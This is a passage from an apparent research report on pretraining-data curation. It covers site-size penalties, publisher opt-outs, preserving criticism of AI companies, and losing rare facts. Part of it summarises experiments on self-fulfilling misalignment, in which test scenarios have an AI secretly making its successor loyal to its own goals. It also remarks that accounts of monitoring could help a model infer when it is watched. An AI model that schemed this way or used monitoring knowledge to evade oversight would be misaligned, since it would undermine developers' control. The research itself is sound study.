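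Models do not always flag unfamiliar sites as suspect. When NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false stories from Dougan's network, they failed to recognize that sites such as the "Boston Times" were propaganda fronts. Training on text from genuine local publishers might help a model spot such impostors, because it could learn the names of a city's real news outlets, but the test did not examine this.

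A model can't learn about an outlet that launched after the model's training data ended, whatever the curator decides. Downweighting matters for outlets that are old enough to appear in a crawl but still too new or too little read to pass the curator's rule.

Small publishers may fare better in live search than in training data. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* found that AI search tools cited a more diverse set of domains than traditional search engines did. That doesn't show that the tools treat small sites fairly, because a diverse set can still consist mostly of well-known sites. Even if they did, being cited in search results would not add a publisher's reporting to the training text.

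### Publishers who want to be left out

Many publishers would welcome exclusion from training, and a downweighting rule does them no harm. An outlet that depends on subscriptions gains little if a chatbot repeats its reporting for free, and its owner may object on principle to a company profiting from the work.

Publishers can express this wish in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may fetch. It names each crawler separately, so a site can refuse OpenAI's GPTBot but admit Google's search crawler. Compliance is voluntary, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the major AI crawlers generally comply.

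News publishers block AI crawlers far more than most businesses do. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) examined archived robots.txt files and found that just under 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked these crawlers, compared with less than 10% of the top retailers. The first blocks appeared in mid-2023.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, classified using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They fetched each site's robots.txt from seven locations worldwide and checked it for rules on 63 AI crawlers and similar agents. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI agent completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies show that the share of reputable sites doing this rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while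 the share of misinformation sites stayed below 10%.

The effect on a corpus could be large. In the table below, the first two rows are the study's counts, the third is the first minus the second, and the last column is calculated from each row's figures.

| | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working sites | 3,299 | 672 | 17% |
| Sites that shut out at least one AI agent | 1,908 | 45 | 2% |
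| Sites that shut out none | 1,391 | 627 | 31% |

If every developer excluded any site that refused any AI agent, misinformation sites would rise from 17% to 31% of this sample. The effect on any one corpus would be smaller, because a site that refuses one crawler may admit another. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites refuse CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, but fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites do, so misinformation sites would make up between 24% and 28% of the sites Common Crawl may fetch. The starting share of 17% reflects how the researchers chose their sites, so the increase is more informative than the shares themselves.

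The list of 63 agents also includes both crawlers that collect training text and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. Some publishers may accept one use and refuse the other, but a count of sites that block "at least one" agent doesn't show which use each site refuses.

The reputable sites were more likely to rank among the million most popular, and a popular site may have more staff to manage crawlers, so these numbers don't show that honesty makes a publisher refuse AI crawlers. Many start-ups may allow these crawlers only because nobody at the company has edited its robots.txt file, so not blocking them is weak evidence of consent.

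Some servers also block crawlers that their robots.txt files don't disallow. About 17% of the reputable sites refused requests identified as coming from either of two crawlers linked to Anthropic, and only about half of those sites had a matching rule in robots.txt. The rest may have relied on a setting from their hosting or security company. A curator who wants to respect publishers' wishes has to check both robots.txt and how the server responds.

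Penalizing sites for being small or new does not reflect any of these choices. It would exclude a start-up that wants chatbots to have information about its work, and it would not protect a large newspaper that objects. A curator who cares about consent can check robots.txt instead.

### How opt-outs change a size penalty

When large reputable outlets refuse to take part, small ones make up more of the reliable news that remains. Removing the small ones then discards a larger share of that news and may do less to keep out unreliable material.

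In this invented pool of 120 news sites, 60% of the large reputable sites, 20% of the small reputable sites and none of the unreliable sites opt out. The penalty removes every small site.

| | Large reputable | Small reputable | Large unreliable | Small unreliable | Unreliable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 40 | 60 | 5 | 15 | 17% |
| Penalty only | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 11% |
| Opt-outs only | 16 | 48 | 5 | 15 | 24% |
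| Penalty and opt-outs | 16 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 24% |

With no opt-outs, the penalty reduces the unreliable share from 17% to 11%. Once the opt-outs take effect, it leaves the share at 24% and removes 48 of the remaining 64 reputable sites. The large unreliable sites remain in every row. Such sites also exist on the real web, where Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 15 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited domains.

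The outcome depends on how often small reputable sites opt out. If 60% of them opted out, the same rate as the large ones here, the opt-outs alone would raise the unreliable share to 33%, and the penalty would then lower it to 24%. A curator should measure opt-outs by site size before adding a penalty. The files are public, and the researchers have released their data and scripts.

Some large outlets could return to the training data if a developer pays to license their archives. A newspaper that began refusing CCBot in 2024 may also still have years of articles in earlier Common Crawl archives, while a start-up that has refused it since launch has none. A filter based on site age would discard articles even from start-ups that do admit the crawler.

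## Critical and dissenting writing about AI

Much criticism of AI appears on personal sites, newsletters and forums, or on websites set up for a single open letter, so a penalty on small sites can remove it. The AI company choosing the text is often the subject of that criticism and may gain from its loss, whereas it gains nothing from losing a town's history pages. Some curators also have a safety reason to reduce this kind of writing, since a model trained on many accounts of AI deceiving people might learn to do the same.

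Statements from insiders are rare. Fortune (2026) described the September 2026 resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023.

Some dissent appears on large sites. Tech Brew (2026) reports that in February, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic posted a resignation letter on X, while Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI announced hers in the New York Times. A traffic penalty would not affect either site, although Common Crawl would miss Hitzig's article anyway because the Times blocks its crawler. According to Futurism, Rosie Campbell explained her departure from OpenAI in her personal Substack newsletter. Her post would count as part of substack.com, an enormous site, if traffic were measured by domain, but it might count as part of a tiny site if traffic were measured by host.

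### Testing the safety argument

The safety argument rests on a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. A model learns from its training text how an AI assistant is likely to behave, so if the text mostly shows AI lying and seizing power, the model may do the same when a developer turns it into an assistant.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer and better text.

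One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the later data, and the researchers replaced the flagged pages with repeats of pages they had kept. Others trained on the same text plus about 1% that language models had written about AI systems with a chance to do harm. The AI behaved well in some versions of this added text and misbehaved in others.

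The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developer's goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers and users want. The synthetic text covered 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, but not the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

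The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results for the same models after post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training is later training on conversations that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
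| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus text about well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Before post-training, filtering reduced misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding text about well-behaved AI reduced them by 36. The added text worked almost as well on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorized answers.

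#### What the blocklist caught

The researchers designed the blocklist to catch as many documents as possible about AI or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people. They labeled 230 such documents and aimed to catch all of them while removing less than 10% of the training data.

A page failed immediately if it contained any of 221 terms. These included fictional villains such as Skynet, the names of nine AI companies and 29 safety organizations, and general terms such as "LLM". A page also failed if it contained both a word such as "robot" and one such as "dangerous" anywhere in its text, so a robot vacuum review that called stairs dangerous would fail.

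The flagged pages included a report on a public meeting about military AI ethics, an essay warning that misapplied AI is "dangerous snake oil", and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. Machine learning terms were among the most common triggers.

The fall from 45% to 31% therefore measures the effect of removing nearly everything about AI, including tutorials, product news and praise. The experiment doesn't show how much of that effect, if any, came from removing criticism. Tice and colleagues think the blocklist is probably unsuitable for training real products.

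#### What the multiple-choice test can show

Before post-training, the test measures which action a model predicts an AI assistant would take. That is very different from measuring what an assistant would do over hours of real work with tools, which models of this size can't handle.

The right answers are also obvious. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test can detect crude differences between small models but would probably miss subtle dishonesty in a large one.

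Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per version, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. When they trained the finished models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on other subjects too, even the model that had trained on text about well-behaved AI.

### How the differences changed after later training

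Post-training shrank the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instructions the model received. The advantage of adding text about well-behaved AI shrank proportionally less, from 36 points to between 22 and 29.

Oddly, the model trained with extra text about misbehaving AI did better after post-training than the filtered model did. One possible explanation is that a model has to learn what bad behavior looks like before later training can discourage it. But when the researchers added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the model chose misaligned actions 42% or 43% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Hostile text can evidently do lasting harm when it is concentrated late in pretraining, but ordinary criticism on the web is thinner and more varied.

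Two later studies suggest that the effects of such text can be fragile. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with the same synthetic documents and a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. The copies still differed on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less. They scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversations, and neither differed significantly from a copy trained without the documents on tests where the model acted as an agent. The experiment left out safety training and did not test filtering.

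In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, then on 8,192 worked examples that were consistent with both following the charter and pursuing profit. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

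Baines and colleagues, however, cite Anthropic research in which the benefits of training on synthetic documents about a model's principles persisted through later reinforcement learning. The evidence is therefore mixed on how long descriptions of AI behavior influence a model, and developers have little reason to assume that critical essays in the pretraining corpus will determine how the finished model acts.

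### Adding text instead of deleting it

Deleting other text brings little further benefit to a developer who can add text about well-behaved AI. In the table, filtering and adding text, compared with only adding it, reduced misaligned choices from 9% to 4% before post-training and from 9% to 7% afterward. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered version did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gains do not justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data. Their results therefore only weakly support deleting criticism, although filtering without adding text did help.

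But adding text can also drown out criticism. The researchers generated an average of 2,815 documents about well-behaved AI for each scenario. If 20 real essays discussed one of those scenarios, the synthetic documents would outnumber them by about 140 to 1. The synthetic text was only about a ninth the size of all the text the blocklist flagged, so it would dominate particular subjects but not writing about AI as a whole.

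Whether this harms dissent depends on what the added text is about. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a model trained on them still learns about the risk. But a developer could generate thousands of articles praising its own safety record, which would compete directly with its critics' writing.

Researchers at AI developers already experiment with synthetic text about their own models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a model specification, a developer's account of how its model should behave. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values depending on the specification. This is a reasonable way to teach a model good behavior, but a similar method might also change the model's answers about its developer.

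Nobody seems to have tested whether adding text about well-behaved AI to training makes a model worse at describing criticism of AI. Tice and colleagues compared their models on seven general tests, and the average score fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.48 with filtering and 0.45 with the added text throughout training. Those tests cover subjects such as arithmetic and general knowledge, so they could easily miss such a loss. The models are public, so a researcher could ask each one to summarize well-known criticisms of AI and compare the answers.

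### Four kinds of text that a crude rule would merge

| Kind of text | Example | Safety reason to reduce it | What a model would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Tice and colleagues' own paper | Real for some pages, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor models | Knowledge that safety researchers need from an assistant |
| Criticism of companies | An open letter accusing a developer of breaking its promises | Weak, because the text is mainly about people's conduct | The allegations and who made them |
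| Skepticism about AI claims | The "snake oil" essay | Very weak, because the text usually describes AI as feeble or misused, not as scheming | Reasons to doubt a product's advertising |
| Planted text posing as any of these | A resignation letter from an employee who never existed | Strong, because the text is deceptive | Nothing of value |

A blocklist like the one above would catch examples of all four kinds. A document can also belong to more than one kind, since a safety researcher may publish an experiment that embarrasses an employer. But the hypothesis about self-fulfilling misalignment concerns how text portrays AI systems, so it gives almost no reason to remove an essay arguing that a company's chatbot is useless.

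Tice and colleagues suggest that selective filtering may still make sense for some technical material. For instance, a detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. A curator could remove such pages and keep the rest of the safety literature.

A penalty based on a site's age or size would also fail to distinguish the four kinds. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It has its own one-page site, and the site's owners added a tag to keep search engines from indexing it, so *AutoPureData*'s rule against unindexed domains would flag it. The statement's signatories include Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, each of whom could confirm or deny signing it.

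A planted letter could list equally famous names, so a curator would need to check them outside the site. In this case, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reproduces the statement and confirms that the organization signed it. That copy also reduces the damage from a penalty, because the wording would survive on an established site. A resignation letter on a personal blog often has no copy elsewhere.

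### An open letter and its coverage

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) quotes its core request on his personal site. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask it to slow AI now.

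Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that the letter's website holds a single sentence followed by signatures. The Olmo 3 rule against pages with fewer than five sentences would probably remove it before a curator considered the site's size or age.

Suppose a curator keeps only the report in Fortune, a large business magazine. Nolan (2026) opens that report, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, by explaining that the employees want tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". A model would learn the most important point from that sentence, but not that the signatories wanted an international effort or that their concern was automated AI development. Because the letter is short, any report that quotes it in full preserves almost everything except the list of names.

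Headlines are less reliable. Notebookcheck's headline says that staff asked Washington to slow AI down, but the summary below it correctly describes a request for tools. If the headline were the only surviving account, a user who asked whether the employees had called for an immediate slowdown could get the wrong answer.

Independent writers added information that the letter didn't contain. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026), a newsletter analysis, distinguishes between preparing the option to slow down and slowing down now. It also quotes a count in which the first 1,095 signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of those companies' employees, including 9.8% of Anthropic's and 1.9% of Google's. The percentages are rough because the employee totals come from LinkedIn, but a model that had only the headline figure of "more than 1,200 employees" might exaggerate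 how widespread the support was.

Coverage doesn't always soften a message. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the harshest charge in *The MisAnthropic Statement* in its headline. But if curation keeps only large outlets, their editors decide which parts of a letter a model can learn, and letters they ignore are left out of the training data.

### The developer's conflict of interest

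A company's own website is usually old, well linked and heavily visited, while its critics may write on new or obscure ones. A penalty on small sites would therefore tend to keep the company's press releases and remove its critics' replies, even if nobody at the company intended this.

#### Reasons for suspicion

Developers have a financial interest in what people learn about them from models. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when the company's reputation could affect its share price. Chatbots that repeated a developer's account of its safety record but had not been trained on the objections would be useful to any company in that position.

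Developers can also cite safety as a respectable reason for removing such text. Since Tice and colleagues' blocklist includes the names of AI companies, a developer that adopted it to reduce misalignment would also remove most news about its own conduct. Outsiders can't inspect most commercial corpora, so they would find it hard to tell an honest safety measure from a self-serving one. Governments that control large publishers have a similar conflict of interest (see "How much protection downweighting gives against seeding").

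#### Reasons for trust

Employees of some AI developers publicly endorse severe criticism. After Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It would be strange for a company to tolerate such statements and secretly delete similar ones from its training data, but researchers who speak freely on social media may have no say in how their colleagues choose text.

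A developer may not benefit from removing warnings about AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies have to gain from such warnings. One answer is that a technology dangerous enough to threaten humanity also sounds valuable. Coxon anticipated this suspicion in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), where he points out that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If warnings raise a company's value, a self-interested developer would keep them and remove essays calling AI overrated.

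Some people who write about the dangers of AI accept filtering as a possible remedy. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* defends the group's AI takeover scenarios against critics who say they teach models to misbehave. The writers think that post-training matters much more than pretraining text, and that one more story among millions has little effect. If later experiments prove them wrong, they would rather have developers filter the training data, which at least leaves people free to publish, than ask everyone to stop discussing the problem.

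The hypothesis about AI characters best supports removing stories about evil machines. It would not justify a developer removing reports about its own broken promises, because the developer would then be protecting its reputation.

#### Checking the effect instead of the motive

Outsiders can't observe a curator's motives, but a developer could publish the percentage of pages its rule removes among those that criticize the developer, those that criticize its rivals, and the companies' own announcements. If the rates were 40%, 40% and 5%, the rule would favor companies over critics in general, without singling out the developer's critics. If every developer used the same rule, switching to a rival's chatbot wouldn't help a user find the missing criticism.

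### How much AI criticism filters remove is unknown

No study appears to have measured how quality filters, or penalties based on a site's size, age or traffic, affect critical writing about AI. The closest figure comes from Tice and colleagues, whose blocklist flagged 9.30% of pretraining data, but they built that list to find text about AI and did not count criticism separately.

Existing results on other writing suggest that filters will treat some kinds of critical writing about AI better than others. Essays about AI policy might score well under filters that favor science and politics. Resignation letters might score lower, because the replica of GPT-3's filter gave lower scores to opinion articles that used "I" or "we".

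A curator could run the before-and-after audit from "How to test whether a filter favors affluent and mainstream sources" on a few hundred known documents, including safety research, criticism of companies, skepticism and, for comparison, company announcements. The curator should also record whether the same text survives on another site, because losing a duplicate affects the model much less than losing the only copy. Planted documents would be harder to sample fairly, since the known examples are the ones that somebody has already caught.

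## What the model and its users lose

In experiments so far, removing poorly linked sites has made little difference to a model's average test score. The more likely harm is the loss of facts that appear on only a few pages, which would barely affect scores on the tests developers normally use.

### Models trained on central or peripheral sites

The most direct evidence comes from *Hubs or Fringes*, in which Badoni and colleagues propose a selection method called WebGraphMix. They began with a corpus that had already been through rule-based filters and deduplication, and gave each page the centrality score of its host in a Common Crawl graph of 13.9 million hosts. They tried two scores, betweenness and Katz centrality, which gives a host credit for connections to other high-scoring hosts. They trained models on pages from the most central hosts, the most peripheral hosts, or a mixture, always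 using the same amount of text.

The larger models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. The table shows their average accuracy on 23 tasks. A model trained on pages chosen uniformly at random scored 39.8%.

| Pages used for training | Ranked by betweenness | Ranked by Katz centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Central only | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| 3 central to 1 peripheral | 41.0% | 41.0% |
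| 1 central to 1 peripheral | 41.4% | 40.8% |
| 1 central to 3 peripheral | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Peripheral only | 40.0% | 40.5% |

Choosing pages with DCLM's quality classifier, which scores the text without using links, gave 42.3%, a better result than using links alone. Combining the classifier with a link-based 1:1 mixture gave 43.8%, the best result in the paper.

Penalizing poorly linked sites makes a curator's selection more like the one in the top row, which scores lowest in both columns. But those scores are only 0.4 and 0.6 points below those of random selection.

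#### Are these gaps larger than chance?

Badoni and colleagues report no repeat runs, so chance variation has to be estimated from other studies. In *ReScraper* (2026), researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two corpora, changing only the random seed. Scores on a similar benchmark had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 0.56 points on other tests, for models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters.

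The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or about 0.6 to 0.8 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only for gaps of at least roughly 1.1 to 1.6 points. The loss from using only central sites is well below that range. The 1:1 mixture's gain of 1.6 points is at the upper end, but it was the best of six mixtures, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the benefit.

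There are other reasons for caution. Three tasks (commonsense questions, matching brackets and law-school logic puzzles) supplied more than half of the mixture's gain. Among models with about 400 million parameters, the same mixture scored 31.5%, one percentage point below random selection. At the larger size, however, five of the six mixtures beat random selection. All 18 combinations of centrality and quality also beat the quality classifier alone, but the researchers compared them all with the same single run of that classifier, so an unlucky run could have made every combination look good.

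### Which tasks gained from each kind of site

The averages hide some larger differences between tasks. These are the 1.4-billion-parameter models again, with accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | Random pages | Central (betweenness) | Peripheral (betweenness) | Central (Katz) | Peripheral (Katz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and factual knowledge | 34.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Commonsense | 57.3 | 56.7 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 57.8 |
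| Reading comprehension | 37.9 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 19.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| *Jeopardy!* trivia (one of the knowledge tasks) | 15.3 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

Peripheral sites did better than central ones on knowledge and commonsense, whichever centrality score was used. The researchers conclude that central sites help more with symbolic reasoning, but their advantage was only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The knowledge category is also loose, since it includes the logic puzzles, which account for almost half of the gain from peripheral sites under betweenness.

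Trivia is the most relevant task, because the model has to produce a fact instead of choosing among answers. Models trained only on central sites scored lower on it than random selection, by 5.2 points under betweenness and 3.3 under Katz centrality. This is weak evidence that peripheral sites contain facts the rest of the web lacks. The 1:1 mixture, which did best overall, scored 13.0% on trivia, also below random selection, and both central-only models did slightly better than random selection on another factual task, completing statements from Wikidata.

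The quality classifier removed most of the trivia penalty. The classifier alone raised the trivia score to 26.8%, and the model trained on pages that were both central and high-quality scored 25.7%. A developer who already filters for quality might therefore lose much less by favoring central sites than the table suggests.

The experiment also replaced every excluded page with another one. A developer who is short of training text can't do that, so the amount of text lost matters as well as the kind.

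### Why unfiltered text can win in the end

Mohri and colleagues studied how good a model can become from a fixed pool of text, with no limit on model size or passes over the text. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, ranging from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with the five filtered versions described in "What crawling and standard filters already remove". They mainly measured how badly each model predicted unseen text, because question tests are noisy for models this small.

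Models with 15 million parameters never did as well when trained on the unfiltered pool as when trained on data from the four looser filters, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better with the unfiltered pool than with any of the five filters.

This is partly because a filtered pool runs out of new text. Suppose a filter keeps the best 13 of every 100 pages. In a short training run, the filtered model sees those 13 pages while the unfiltered model sees 13 random ones, most of them poor, so the filtered model does better. In a very long run, the filtered model sees the same 13 pages many times and learns little more. The unfiltered model has seen them too, along with anything useful in the other 87.

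The other part is capacity. A small model has to use some of its limited capacity on junk, but a large one can learn the junk separately without damaging what it learns from good text. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that can represent r independent patterns. Its avoidable error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns that don't fit:

avoidable error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

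If three patterns have strengths 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for two has an avoidable error of 1, while a model with room for all three has none. Adding junk patterns does harm only when the model has too little room.

In one experiment, researchers added deliberately bad text to the training pool. Random strings of letters hurt small models, but the damage shrank as models grew. Web pages with their words in random order eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model, unless they outnumbered the original text by eight to one. A scrambled sentence about Paris still shows that "Paris" and "France" occur together.

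#### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ operations

With larger pools, a model needs much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three over a 2-billion-token pool and ten over the 10-billion-token pool. An 80-million-parameter model never reached that point on the largest pool.

Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens. They estimated the computation in a training run with a standard formula:

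operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The projection was made twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the pool. Both versions put the point where unfiltered text would do better at about 10³⁰ operations, but they imply very different training runs. By the same formula, the first requires a model with about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes over the pool, and the second requires about 170 trillion parameters.

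The projection assumes that a trend measured on pools of up to 10 billion tokens holds for a pool 24,000 times as large. It compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, not with text filtered by a stricter quality classifier. It also assumes conventional models, in which every parameter is active for every token, and a crawl from before 2023, when the web contained less machine-written text.

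Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, based on a 2025 model. They project that unfiltered text would catch up with filtered text at 2,000 times that amount. Runs have probably grown since then, but the forecast they cite for 2030, 10²⁹ operations, is still only a tenth of what unfiltered text would need. Their results don't show that filtering is a mistake for a developer training on the whole web today.

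#### Junk is different from plausible falsehoods

The added text did not include the fluent, believable lies that a seeding campaign supplies. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if it saw enough pages naming Copenhagen. Their results therefore give no reason to think planted text is harmless.

Researchers checked how often ordinary web pages contradict known answers. For questions in four academic subjects, they searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, classify them. In three subjects, there were 12 to 16 supporting pages for every contradicting one, and in the fourth the model found no contradicting pages. But the researchers chose subjects with distinctive keywords, and a campaign to spread false answers would probably target questions that few pages answer.

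They also give a simple condition for when a filter improves accuracy. In their model, the chance of a correct answer equals the share of relevant training text that supports it. Suppose this share is p, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct text and b of the incorrect text. The new share is:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

A penalty on small sites raises the share of correct text only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the incorrect text than of the correct text. Suppose 90% of the text on a question is correct. If the penalty keeps 50% of the correct text and 20% of the incorrect text, the correct share rises to 96%. On another question, also starting at 90%, suppose large sites repeat a myth and specialists correct it on small ones. If the penalty keeps 10% of the correct text and 20% of the incorrect text, the correct share falls to 82%. The same penalty can therefore make a model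 more accurate on one question and less accurate on another.

### When repeating a strict selection works better

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Training ten times on DCLM-Baseline gave better results than training once on the RefinedWeb text it was filtered from, which is ten times larger.

Repeating text encourages a model to memorize it. Developers can counter this with weight decay, which pushes the model's parameters toward zero. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 after ten passes over the strict selection with the usual weight decay, and 0.523 with the weight decay doubled. That was still below the 0.550 it scored after one pass over ten times as much equally strict text.

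The two studies differ in which resource was scarce. Fang and colleagues fixed the total number of tokens the model processed, so the larger set got only one pass. Mohri and colleagues let every pool have as many passes as were useful, which gave the model time to benefit from the larger pool. A developer with limited computation therefore gains more from using better text, while one with abundant computation and little text gains more from keeping additional pages. In the latter situation, Fang and colleagues also expect a couple of passes over the looser selection to work better than many passes over the strict one.

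Penalizing small sites is likely to lower an English-language model's average performance only slightly, because there is plenty of other text. The loss could be larger in a small language or a specialist subject, where the developer may already be training on all the available text more than once. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text, and that tiny hand-picked collections lack diversity.

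Fang and colleagues also found that widely copied documents make good training text. They kept only documents with at least seven near-copies, reduced each group to a single copy, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 45.8 on the main benchmark, compared with 44.4 for a random selection, even though the rule discarded more than 96% of the documents. The same rule would discard a parish record that exists on only one website, and the loss would not show up in the benchmark score. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may remove knowledge their tests don't measure.

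### Facts that appear on only a few pages

A fact usually has to appear several times in the training data before a model can recall it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured this by adding biographies of 20,000 invented people to a corpus of 1 billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

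These models had about 40 million parameters, so the numbers may not hold for commercial models. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved rapidly up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000, on a different test with different invented facts. The threshold varies, but both experiments show that removing pages matters most for facts that appear on few pages.

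The table below uses invented facts to show how this works. The last column assumes each page on a small site has a 25% chance of entering the corpus.

| Fact | All pages | Pages on small sites | Pages left after removal | Expected pages after downweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year a national museum opened | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,625 |
| Year a village well closed | 40 | 36 | 4 | 13 |
| Which tides stop a local ferry | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |

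The museum's opening year remains common enough for any of these models to learn. By Lu and Zhang's figures, the fact about the village well starts out common enough to learn and barely remains so if the curator downweights small sites, but it becomes too rare if the curator removes them. Their models probably wouldn't learn the ferry fact in any case. A larger model might learn it from six pages, but not if the curator removes them all.

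Repeating the surviving pages only partly makes up for losing the others. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites research in which a model gradually loses what it gains from each exposure to a fact unless the fact comes up again, so repetition helps. But it also cites evidence that models recall a fact better after seeing it worded in different ways. A model would therefore probably learn less from four pages repeated ten times than from 40 pages by different writers.

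#### Larger models still recall less about rare subjects

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 existing models by asking each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checking whether the references were real and relevant. They used the number of published works on a topic as a rough measure of how much training text discusses it. For 16 models of known size, this formula accounted for 60% of the variation in scores:

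score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 1.48 log₁₀(model size) + 0.46 log₁₀(works on the topic) − 5.19

A tenfold drop in the number of works lowers z by 0.46. That reduces a score of 0.90 to 0.85 and a score of 0.50 to 0.39, so the loss is larger on subjects where the model's score starts near 0.50.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout, a topic with 32 works. Each score is based on at most ten references, and the study is observational, so neither the formula nor this comparison proves that removing text lowers scores. But the pattern fits the controlled experiments and suggests that larger models reduce the problem without eliminating it.

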